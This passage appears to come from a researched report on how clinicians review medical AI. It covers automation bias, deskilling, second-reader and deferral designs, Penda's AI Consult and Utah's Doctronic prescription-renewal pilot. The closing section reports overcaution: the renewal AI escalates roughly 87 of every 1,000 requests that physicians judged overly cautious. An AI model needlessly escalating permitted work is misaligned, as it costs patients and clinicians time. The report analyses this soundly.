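| Growths in the large bowel | 27.1% | 42% | 5% | 12% | 19.8% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 22.2% | 86% | 11% | 11% | 11.8% |

In the first four studies, the final decisions contained more errors than the AI's own answers. The radiologists reading knee scans corrected two-thirds of the AI's mistakes, but they also overturned a fifth of its correct answers, and the AI had four times as many correct answers as mistakes. Review helped in the last three studies.

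In all seven studies, though, the clinicians did better with the AI than alone. That is encouraging for a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI tool. But Premise 4 depends on whether the AI does better with a reviewer than without one, and the results on that are mixed.

These studies can't show how review would work in an ordinary clinic, because five of them used a simulated AI and the AI's error rate was high in all seven. Review helped in both studies that used a real system. If the same clinicians reviewed an AI that erred in 2% of cases, and their *d* and *f* stayed the same, their review would increase the number of errors in all seven tasks. But *d* and *f* would probably change. AHRQ notes that people monitor highly reliable automated systems less closely, which lowers *d*. They may also overturn fewer correct answers, which lowers *f*. Campagner and colleagues call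 the first effect part of a "dominance trap," in which a strong AI can discourage the human corrections that would have made the pair better than the AI alone.

### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to accept wrong advice when they would have judged correctly on their own, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alert.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong advice affected 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong,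 inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25%, and very experienced ones 46%.

The least experienced readers therefore had a *d* of about 20% and an *f* of about 20%. With the experiment's 30% rate of wrong suggestions, they would get about 38% of their ratings wrong, which is worse than copying the AI every time. The most experienced would get about 29% wrong, roughly the same as copying it. Sánchez points out that systems in clinical use err far less often than the AI in the experiment, and that the readings did not affect any patients. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but it does not show how much harm this does in practice.

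An AI's failure to give an alert can be just as dangerous. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small and had an unusually large number of AI errors, but it suggests that readers may treat an unmarked image as safe.

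The problem may come partly from relying on advice of any kind, not just advice from AI. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Hospitals would still have this problem if they replaced AI with a second doctor's opinion.

Clinicians may also fail to notice when an AI misleads them. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 crossover study in which automation bias was associated with nearly half of the errors that clinicians made with AI. In interviews, all of the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

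Training does not reliably keep an AI's errors from misleading people. One trial recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy and gave some of them language-model advice altered to include serious errors in three of six cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the ones who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

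Not every study finds such an effect. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians were right about 25% of the time when the AI was wrong, and they did no better on those cases without AI. The cases were evidently hard, so there were few correct judgements for wrong advice to change. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, a classifier could not distinguish physicians' notes from consultations with the chatbot's help from notes from consultations without it. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how physicians would respond to a wrong suggestion.

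*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) provides the largest record from everyday practice. It covers more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, which nearly 400 radiologists read as a hospital system introduced an AI tool. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

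The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that the radiologists learned to recognise when the AI was right, which would lower *f*, or that they stopped checking carefully, which would lower *d*. A hospital that tracks only how often its doctors disagree with an AI can't tell which has happened. Suppose an AI errs in 10% of cases. A reviewer with *d* = 60% and *f* = 3% overrides 8.7% of its outputs and reduces the error rate to 6.7%. Another reviewer, with *d* = 33% and *f* = 6%, also overrides 8.7% of outputs but raises the error rate to 12.1%.

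### Physicians working with language models

The best-known trial of a language model as a diagnostic aid used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All had their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis without knowing which group a physician was in.

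The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a plausible range from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. Sánchez notes that the trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that physicians with GPT-4 spent 519 seconds on each case and those without it spent 565, a difference that could also be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, 16 points more than the physicians who used it.

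The researchers suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck with their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of these explanations. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) notes that many participants in such studies had never used advanced generative AI. Physicians who use it daily might do better.

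*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a more encouraging result from a second GPT-4 trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) conducted a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, many of them from outside medicine. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone. Although the experiments predate current models, this pattern counts against premise 4 because models have improved much faster than doctors.

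Newer trials have tried to structure how physicians work with AI instead of just giving them a chatbot. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians and a customised GPT system each diagnosed the cases independently. The system then summarised where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, and commented on both views. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, those who gave their own opinion first averaged 82%, and those with traditional resources averaged 75%. The AI alone scored 90%, not significantly different from either collaborative group's score. Well-designed collaboration clearly helped these clinicians, but the trial found no evidence that they did better than the AI alone.

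*First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4, with 101 fully qualified US physicians, using cases from generalists' real requests for specialist advice. The physicians did better when they could use GPT-5.4, or any tool they liked, than when they had to work without AI. Those who could use AI but didn't did much worse than those who used it. That gap may partly reflect differences between the physicians, because they chose for themselves whether to use it.

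A hospital would most want a human check on the hardest cases. Ong, Seo and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that compared clinicians with pilots, gave clinicians difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Greengrass reports that the clinicians became more confident with the AI and found the work easier, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one or kept a wrong answer. In about a third of cases the rise in confidence was unjustified. A clinician who feels surer but is wrong has less reason to ask a colleague.

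Sánchez offers a plausible explanation for why AI assistance has worked better in detecting growths and tumours than in open-ended diagnosis. When software marks a spot on an image, a doctor can check it quickly by looking at it. When a language model proposes a diagnosis in fluent prose, checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

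If this is right, premise 4 is more likely to hold when a reviewer can check an output against a separate fact, such as a dabigatran dose against a kidney test. It will also hold for some reviewers and not others. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* reports that AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others', so a hospital cannot take *d* and *f* from a published average.

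### Do doctors lose the skill they need?

Even good reviewers may become less skilled after they start working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

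The study does not establish that the endoscopists searched less well because they had come to rely on the AI, since it was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have been different after AI was introduced, and other things may have changed over the six months. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a lower detection rate after exposure to AI. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports another objection, that the total number of procedures had risen, so the endoscopists may have been tired. If fatigue was the cause, lighter schedules would help more than practice without AI.

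Three months is also too short to show that any loss is lasting. In a separate randomised trial, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was in use, so a lower detection rate without AI doesn't mean patients are worse off overall. The loss matters when the AI is unavailable or misses something. Sánchez found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI routinely, so the loss is an early warning rather than an established effect.

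Trainees may face a greater risk, because they could fail to acquire the skill at all, which Greengrass calls "never-skilling". A young doctor who always receives a list of diagnoses from an AI may never learn to tell similar diseases apart, and may also pick up the AI's mistakes. Greengrass proposes testing doctors without AI from time to time. Doctors who once had a skill should recover it quickly with practice, but the others would need to learn it from scratch.

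The case for review would gradually weaken as reviewers lost skill. If *d* fell from 60% to 45% and *f* stayed at 3%, the break-even error rate would rise from 4.8% to 6.3%. For an AI that errs in 5% of cases, review would go from slightly helpful to harmful, even though neither the AI nor the hospital's procedure had changed.

### What makes reviewers better

Asking clinicians to judge a case before they see the AI's answer should protect them from automation bias, and it is the remedy with the most evidence. In the knee study, radiologists who had been right while the AI was wrong switched to its answer in only 21 of 223 cases. But when the radiologists were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer in 238 of 284 cases. Committing to an answer first may have made them more likely to reject the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, raising both *d* and *f*. This is a guess,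 because the study had no group that saw the AI's answer first.

Trials have found little difference between using the AI before and after reaching one's own diagnosis. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the order made no significant difference. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians who used the AI while reasoning did about as well as those who used it afterwards, and sometimes better. However, in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), ophthalmologists recorded their own diagnoses first and improved even when the AI's top choice was worse than theirs. They seem to have used its output to reorder their own list instead of adopting its answer.

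Judging first is therefore a reasonable default, but it is laborious because the clinician has to do the whole task before the AI can help. It is also unsuitable for emergencies. Greengrass would show the AI's answer immediately for a suspected stroke or a dangerous blood result that the clinician has not noticed.

The case for limiting workload is strong but indirect. AHRQ reports that automation bias is worse under time pressure and high workload. The physicians who made better treatment decisions with GPT-4 spent about two extra minutes on each case, which is more than three times the *total* time available for each prescription in the clinic with 200 prescriptions a day. No trial seems to have tested whether capping the number of cases raises *d*, or where the cap should be.

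Radiologists at hospitals that adopt AI may be reading more scans. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's study, the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Reading speed was stable and patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of how well radiologists catch an AI's errors.

Planting test errors would address a different problem: people tend to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 laboratory experiment modelled on baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Someone reviewing a very accurate AI also rarely sees errors. Airports already insert fake weapons into real X-ray images, partly to keep security staff alert. A hospital could similarly add a few wrong recommendations to a doctor's queue, with software that blocks them from reaching patients.

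It is unknown whether this would raise *d* in medicine. Researchers such as Dratsch and colleagues have planted errors to measure automation bias, but apparently not to reduce it. Measuring *d* would still be useful, because a hospital seldom knows how many real errors its reviewers miss. Estimating a *d* of about 60% to within 10 points takes roughly 90 planted errors, or about four months at one per working day. The planted errors would also have to resemble the AI's real ones, because a doctor who spots a hundredfold overdose may still miss a plausible dose that is too high for a patient with failing kidneys.

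Showing the AI's uncertainty could raise *d* and lower *f* by directing reviewers to likely errors, if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested a related idea, helping people calibrate their confidence in their own judgement. People then tended to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence matched its correctness and increased them when it did not.

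Current models often do not meet that condition. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked three models to rate their confidence in a diagnosis out of five. Across 318 cases, their average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.2 and hardly varied with how difficult the dermatologists found the case. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from seeing these ratings. A model trained to express uncertainty may do better. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, such a model helped experts recognise and explain uncertain cases but did not substantially improve their diagnostic accuracy.

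Another approach is to hide the AI's answer in some cases. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports Pranav Rajpurkar's randomised study of 227 radiologists, in which AI reduced errors by 10 percentage points when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident. Rajpurkar proposes using the radiologist's confidence and the AI's to decide when to show the AI's answer. This would spare radiologists much unhelpful advice, but a radiologist who was confident and wrong would not see the answer that could have corrected the mistake.

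## Checking before the AI's output takes effect

A clinic that wants people to check an AI's work before it affects patients can have the AI draft a plan for a clinician to approve, have a clinician make the plan and the AI flag possible problems, or divide the cases between them. These arrangements take different amounts of a clinician's time and let different errors through.

### Approving every case

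In the strictest arrangement, a physician must approve every diagnosis and treatment plan before it reaches the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with g-AMIE, a Google system built on a Gemini language model. g-AMIE questions the patient by text chat but may not suggest a diagnosis or treatment. A second program checks every reply and rewrites any that contain such advice. After the chat, g-AMIE writes a case note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reviews the transcript, note and message side by side, edits whatever seems wrong, and either sends the message or arranges to follow up with the patient directly.

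Patient actors played each of 60 scripted cases three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same ban on giving advice, and the reviewing physicians did not know who had questioned the patient. In an automated check against the scripts, g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Clinicians do not normally work under such a ban, so the study probably understates their ability, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge.

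Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, so work that used to take a physician ten hours would still take about six. The saving over an ordinary visit could be smaller, because talking is faster than typing.

The reviewing physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13, so its diagnoses would have been better overall without the review. The edits helped more often when a person had written the draft, improving 12 of the early-career physicians' diagnoses and 10 of the other clinicians'. Some edits, such as adding an instruction to escalate care, may have made patients safer without improving the diagnosis.

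A physician who approves the plan may also miss problems that arose earlier. Raters found that g-AMIE gave individual advice in 10% of its chats despite the second program, and patients read that advice before any physician saw it. g-AMIE also covered only 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important. The clinicians covered even fewer, but a reviewer reading a tidy note may not notice that questions are missing.

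A physician who watches the chat live can correct bad advice immediately. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. The patients chatted with a related system, AMIE, before an urgent care appointment. AMIE told them about possible diagnoses while a physician followed on a shared screen, ready to interrupt. No physician had to stop a chat, but physicians stepped in with a comment three times, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

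Even with no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%. The study also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Live supervision requires a physician for every chat, in addition to the one who sees the patient afterwards, so it is better suited to early testing than to routine care.

The clinicians who saw these patients up to five days later were supposed to have the transcript beforehand. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to read it, so the planned review did not take place in more than a quarter of these cases. Research staff sent the transcripts by email, which took time.

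### The AI as a second reader

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI software first estimated the risk of cancer from each mammogram. One or two radiologists then read the images, depending on the estimated risk, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

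Ratti and Zuchowski cite early results from this trial. The full trial randomly assigned 105,934 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. The table combines figures from both papers.

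| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists in the AI group found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. No other design for checking an AI before it affects patients has such strong evidence from real care.

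The result for interval cancers is less clear than some coverage suggests. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That is the trial's best estimate, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard.

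Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists would presumably have found some of the other additional cancers at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The results do not show how many cancers belong to each group, or whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

The workload fell because most women in the AI group had one radiologist instead of two. If the software gives a mammogram with a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads it, and the low score may reassure them. In the small eye-tracking study, British readers missed many more of the cancers that the AI had not marked. MASAI suggests that any such effect did not outweigh the benefits, since interval cancers did not clearly increase. But the AI both chose the number of readers and marked the images, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. Hospitals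 in the United States could not save work this way without leaving some images to the AI alone, because usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram there.

### The clinician decides first and the AI objects

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, AI checks the clinician's decisions, which reverses the usual order. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and often work without a doctor. The officer examines the patient and types the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment into the medical record. Each time the officer finishes one of these parts, a tool called AI Consult sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means it found no concerns. A yellow bell marks advice the officer can ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red warning before continuing but can still keep the original decision.

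Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect. A specialist then confirmed the defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says the child would have gone home on any other day.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe several attempts to get the timing of the check right. An earlier version ran only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda also tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

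Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of the records. Clinicians with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That amounts to one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, a considerable difference for a busy clinic.

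There are reasons to be cautious about these results. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians rated written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Two physicians rating the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

At first, clinicians largely ignored the warnings, leaving 35–40% of visits with an unresolved red warning, about the same as colleagues whose warnings were hidden. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers, and the figure dropped to 20%. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had repeatedly generated warnings to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. The tool did not yet display its warnings reliably,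 and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

Too many warnings make this worse, because clinicians stop reading them. Penda had to relax the tool's criteria after it flagged incomplete medical histories too often. Thongprayoon and colleagues describe the same problem in kidney care, where alerts with fixed thresholds often don't account for the patient's circumstances. But a tool that gives fewer warnings also misses more problems. Even among visits that ended with a green tick for treatment, the physicians found treatment errors in 34%, compared with 68% of visits that ended in red.

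In June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial that tested whether AI Consult improved outcomes for 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. A small benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time in the earlier study may not be inevitable.

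This design can improve care only as far as clinicians respond well to the AI's warnings, and in the trial they often didn't. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases. Clinicians in this trial had no added incentives to act on the warnings, which may explain some of the difference from the earlier study.

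Even so, this order has an advantage over approving an AI's draft. The clinician decides first, so if the AI misses an error, the patient gets the care they would have had anyway. The AI can cause harm only if it raises a wrong objection and the clinician accepts it, and the panel considered only 4% of the reviewed advice unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the warnings. Over the earlier study, the share of visits in which the tool's first check of any part came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings, and stayed level among those who could not. However, every patient still needs a clinician, so the design does not help people who cannot see one.

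### Deferral

Deferral saves more of the clinician's time because the AI decides some cases by itself and hands the rest to a person. ChestLink does this with chest X-rays. In the simplest form of deferral, the AI's answer stands if its confidence is above a threshold the developer sets, and otherwise a clinician decides.

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases. It is confident about 700 and wrong in 1% of those, which makes 7 errors. It is unsure about the other 300 and wrong in 20% of those, which makes 60. Clinicians are wrong in 8% of cases of either kind. If they take over the 300 uncertain cases, they make 24 errors there, and the total falls to 31. That is less than half of the 67 errors the AI would make alone or the 80 the clinicians would make alone.

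If the same system moves to a hospital with different patients or scanners and its error rate on the confident cases rises to 9%, it will make 63 errors among the 700 cases that no clinician sees.

| Who decides | Errors at the first hospital | Errors at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 67 | 123 |
| Clinicians alone | 80 | 80 |
| Deferral | 31 | 87 |

The new hospital would do better without the AI. Clinicians decide the 300 uncertain cases whether the hospital uses deferral or no AI at all, so only the other 700 can make a difference. If *a* is the AI's error rate on the cases it keeps and *h* is the clinicians' error rate on those same cases, deferral beats clinicians alone only if

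*a* < *h*

At the new hospital, *a* is 9% and *h* is 8%. The clinicians there could not easily notice the problem, because they still receive 300 cases per 1,000 and those cases are no harder than before. They would discover the other errors only if patients came to harm or someone checked a sample of the AI's decisions afterwards.

Developers cannot count on an AI to become less confident and hand over more cases when distribution shift makes them unfamiliar, because neural networks are often overconfident. Jia and colleagues note this overconfidence in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, and add that researchers have not agreed on the best way to measure an AI's confidence.

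The example also favors deferral by assuming that clinicians find every case equally hard. A scan that is hard for the AI is probably hard for a radiologist too. Suppose clinicians err in 5% of the cases the AI finds easy and 15% of those it finds hard. Clinicians working alone still make 80 errors, but deferral now results in 52 instead of 31. The AI also has less room to deteriorate, since deferral becomes worse than clinicians alone once *a* exceeds 5%.

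The best-known deferral system is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research. It uses past cases to learn when the AI's reading is more likely to be right than a clinician's. On stored British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers and an arbitrator, without missing more cancers, and it cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5–15% when paired with three of five commercial AI systems. Researchers calculated these results from old records, so they don't measure how clinicians and patients would fare with CoDoC in use.

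Later studies suggest smaller savings. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) used records from a chest X-ray tool already in service to predict when radiologists would disagree with the AI. They disagreed in 6.5% of cases on average. The proposed system would reduce the clinicians' burden by only 4.8%, even though just 5% of the disagreements on urgent findings would get a second reading. ChestLink also left most X-rays to radiologists in its Danish test. A hospital might therefore not get the two-thirds reduction reported in the CoDoC study.

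### Sorting cases by confidence and stakes

Jia and colleagues object that CoDoC uses the AI's confidence but doesn't account for how much the decision matters. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that one patient can safely renew dabigatran, the blood thinner from the earlier example, and 80% sure that another can safely renew a skin cream. A rule based on confidence would send the skin cream renewal to a physician and approve the dabigatran renewal without review. If a wrong dabigatran renewal does 100 times as much harm as a wrong skin cream renewal, the unchecked decision has five times the expected harm (1% × 100, against 20% × 1).

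Jia and colleagues would therefore send each case down one of three routes: AI only, clinician only, or both together. The route would depend on factors including confidence, the importance of the decision, the patient's history, and the kinds of case in which the AI or clinicians are known to go wrong. For example, some software for detecting prostate cancer has trouble with unusual forms of the disease, so a hospital could send suspected cases of those forms to a pathologist. Jia and colleagues also insist that developers review the routing rules whenever they update the AI.

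One example is software that examines biopsies of the large bowel. It could report some normal samples by itself, but abnormal ones would go to a pathologist even if the AI was confident. Large-bowel biopsies make up about 10% of a laboratory's tissue requests, and 30–40% of them are normal. Even if the software cleared every normal sample, it would spare pathologists only 3–4% of the laboratory's requests.

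Two earlier proposals also let AI report only confident normal results. Smith and colleagues suggested this for chest X-rays, with everything else going through the hospital's usual process. Leibig and colleagues added a safety net for mammograms. The radiologist reads the remaining images without seeing the AI's answer, but gets a warning after missing something the AI is confident about. This combines deferral with the order Penda uses. On stored images, the combination improved sensitivity by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0% compared with radiologists alone.

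All these proposals give abnormal results priority for human review, which is only partly right because the most important result is not always the one that does the most harm if it is wrong. In screening, a false "cancer" result usually leads to further tests that expose the mistake, but a patient with a false "normal" result is sent home and may not be checked again for a year or more. Letting the AI report normal results can still be safe, but only if it almost never misses a serious abnormality.

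High stakes alone do not justify handing a case to a person. If the AI is wrong about 1% of dabigatran renewals and a physician deciding alone would be wrong about 8%, giving the decision to the physician increases the expected harm, and the increase is larger if the drug's side effects are worse. Sending such a case to a person makes sense only if the AI and the person together do better than the AI alone.

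One way to check an AI's prescription before it takes effect is to require a physician and the AI to agree, and to withhold the prescription until someone has resolved any disagreement. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.08% of cases. They would disagree in about 9%, and most of those delays would be unnecessary. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a physician who sees the AI's answer first will tend to accept it. Patients also need to be safe while they wait. A patient can usually manage a day's delay for a skin cream, but someone about to run out of a blood thinner may need a short emergency supply.

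A hospital can sort cases by stakes only if it knows the stakes before anyone decides. It does for a prescription renewal, because the drug's name is on the request. New symptoms, such as the headache discussed earlier, are harder to sort. Companies can also restrict the whole product. According to Brodeur and colleagues, Hippocratic AI's agents take on only low-risk tasks that involve no diagnosis, and are built to hand over to nurses. Lazaros and colleagues mention another practical limit, the supply of qualified people. If no clinician is available at night, a case that the AI hands over may wait until morning, however serious it is.

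## Releasing the AI in stages: Utah's prescription renewals

A hospital that uses deferral trusts the AI from the first day with any case the AI is confident about. In a staged release, people check every case at first, then fewer as evidence of safe performance builds up. Utah is trying this with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. The state has published the contract, so outsiders can work out how much the checks can detect.

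Only licensed professionals may prescribe drugs in Utah. In October 2025 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic for 12 months. They did this under a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which the state suspends particular rules while a company tests a product under supervision. Patients began using the service around the start of 2026.

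### What the agreement allows

Both parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), despite the word "draft" in its title. Under the agreement, a patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service that holds records of the medicines patients have collected. It then asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working, and about any side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If it approves the renewal, it sends the pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days' supply, marked as coming from an AI. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

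The contract lists 192 drugs, from vitamin C to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, because in the same memo the office proposes requiring recent blood tests for two drugs on the list, apixaban and the blood-pressure pill chlorthalidone.

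The software must hand a request to a Utah-licensed physician if:

- Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule;
- the information it has conflicts;
- the case falls outside clinical guidelines or is more complex than set thresholds allow;
- the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine;
- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician.

The contract divides the rollout into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. The contract names benchmarks for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure that Doctronic must reach.

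Some press accounts give different numbers. Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* put the first threshold at 250 renewals in each class of medication, which matches an amended contract. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two. That figure probably belongs to phase three, because the contract calls for physicians to review every case in phase two, and state officials described phase two similarly in April.

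The pilot was still in phase one in July, when *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The original 12 months ended in October, and the state does not seem to have announced an extension or a move to phase two. A physician has approved every renewal in the period for which the state has released results, although Becker's Hospital Review said in January that the renewals happened "without physician involvement". Utah has therefore tested level A2 on the clinical scale, where a person releases each action, and has little direct evidence yet about A3.

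### The first five months

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For the rest, the first physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. The AI escalated the other 28% of requests, and physicians judged 69% of those escalations appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, that comes to roughly the following.

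| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Neither agreed without more information | 22 |
| **AI escalated to a physician** | **280** |
| Physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
| Physician thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The AI errs on the side of caution, which the state welcomes. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the office wants to reduce overcaution in the long term, but quotes it as saying "we aren't rushing to see that happen."

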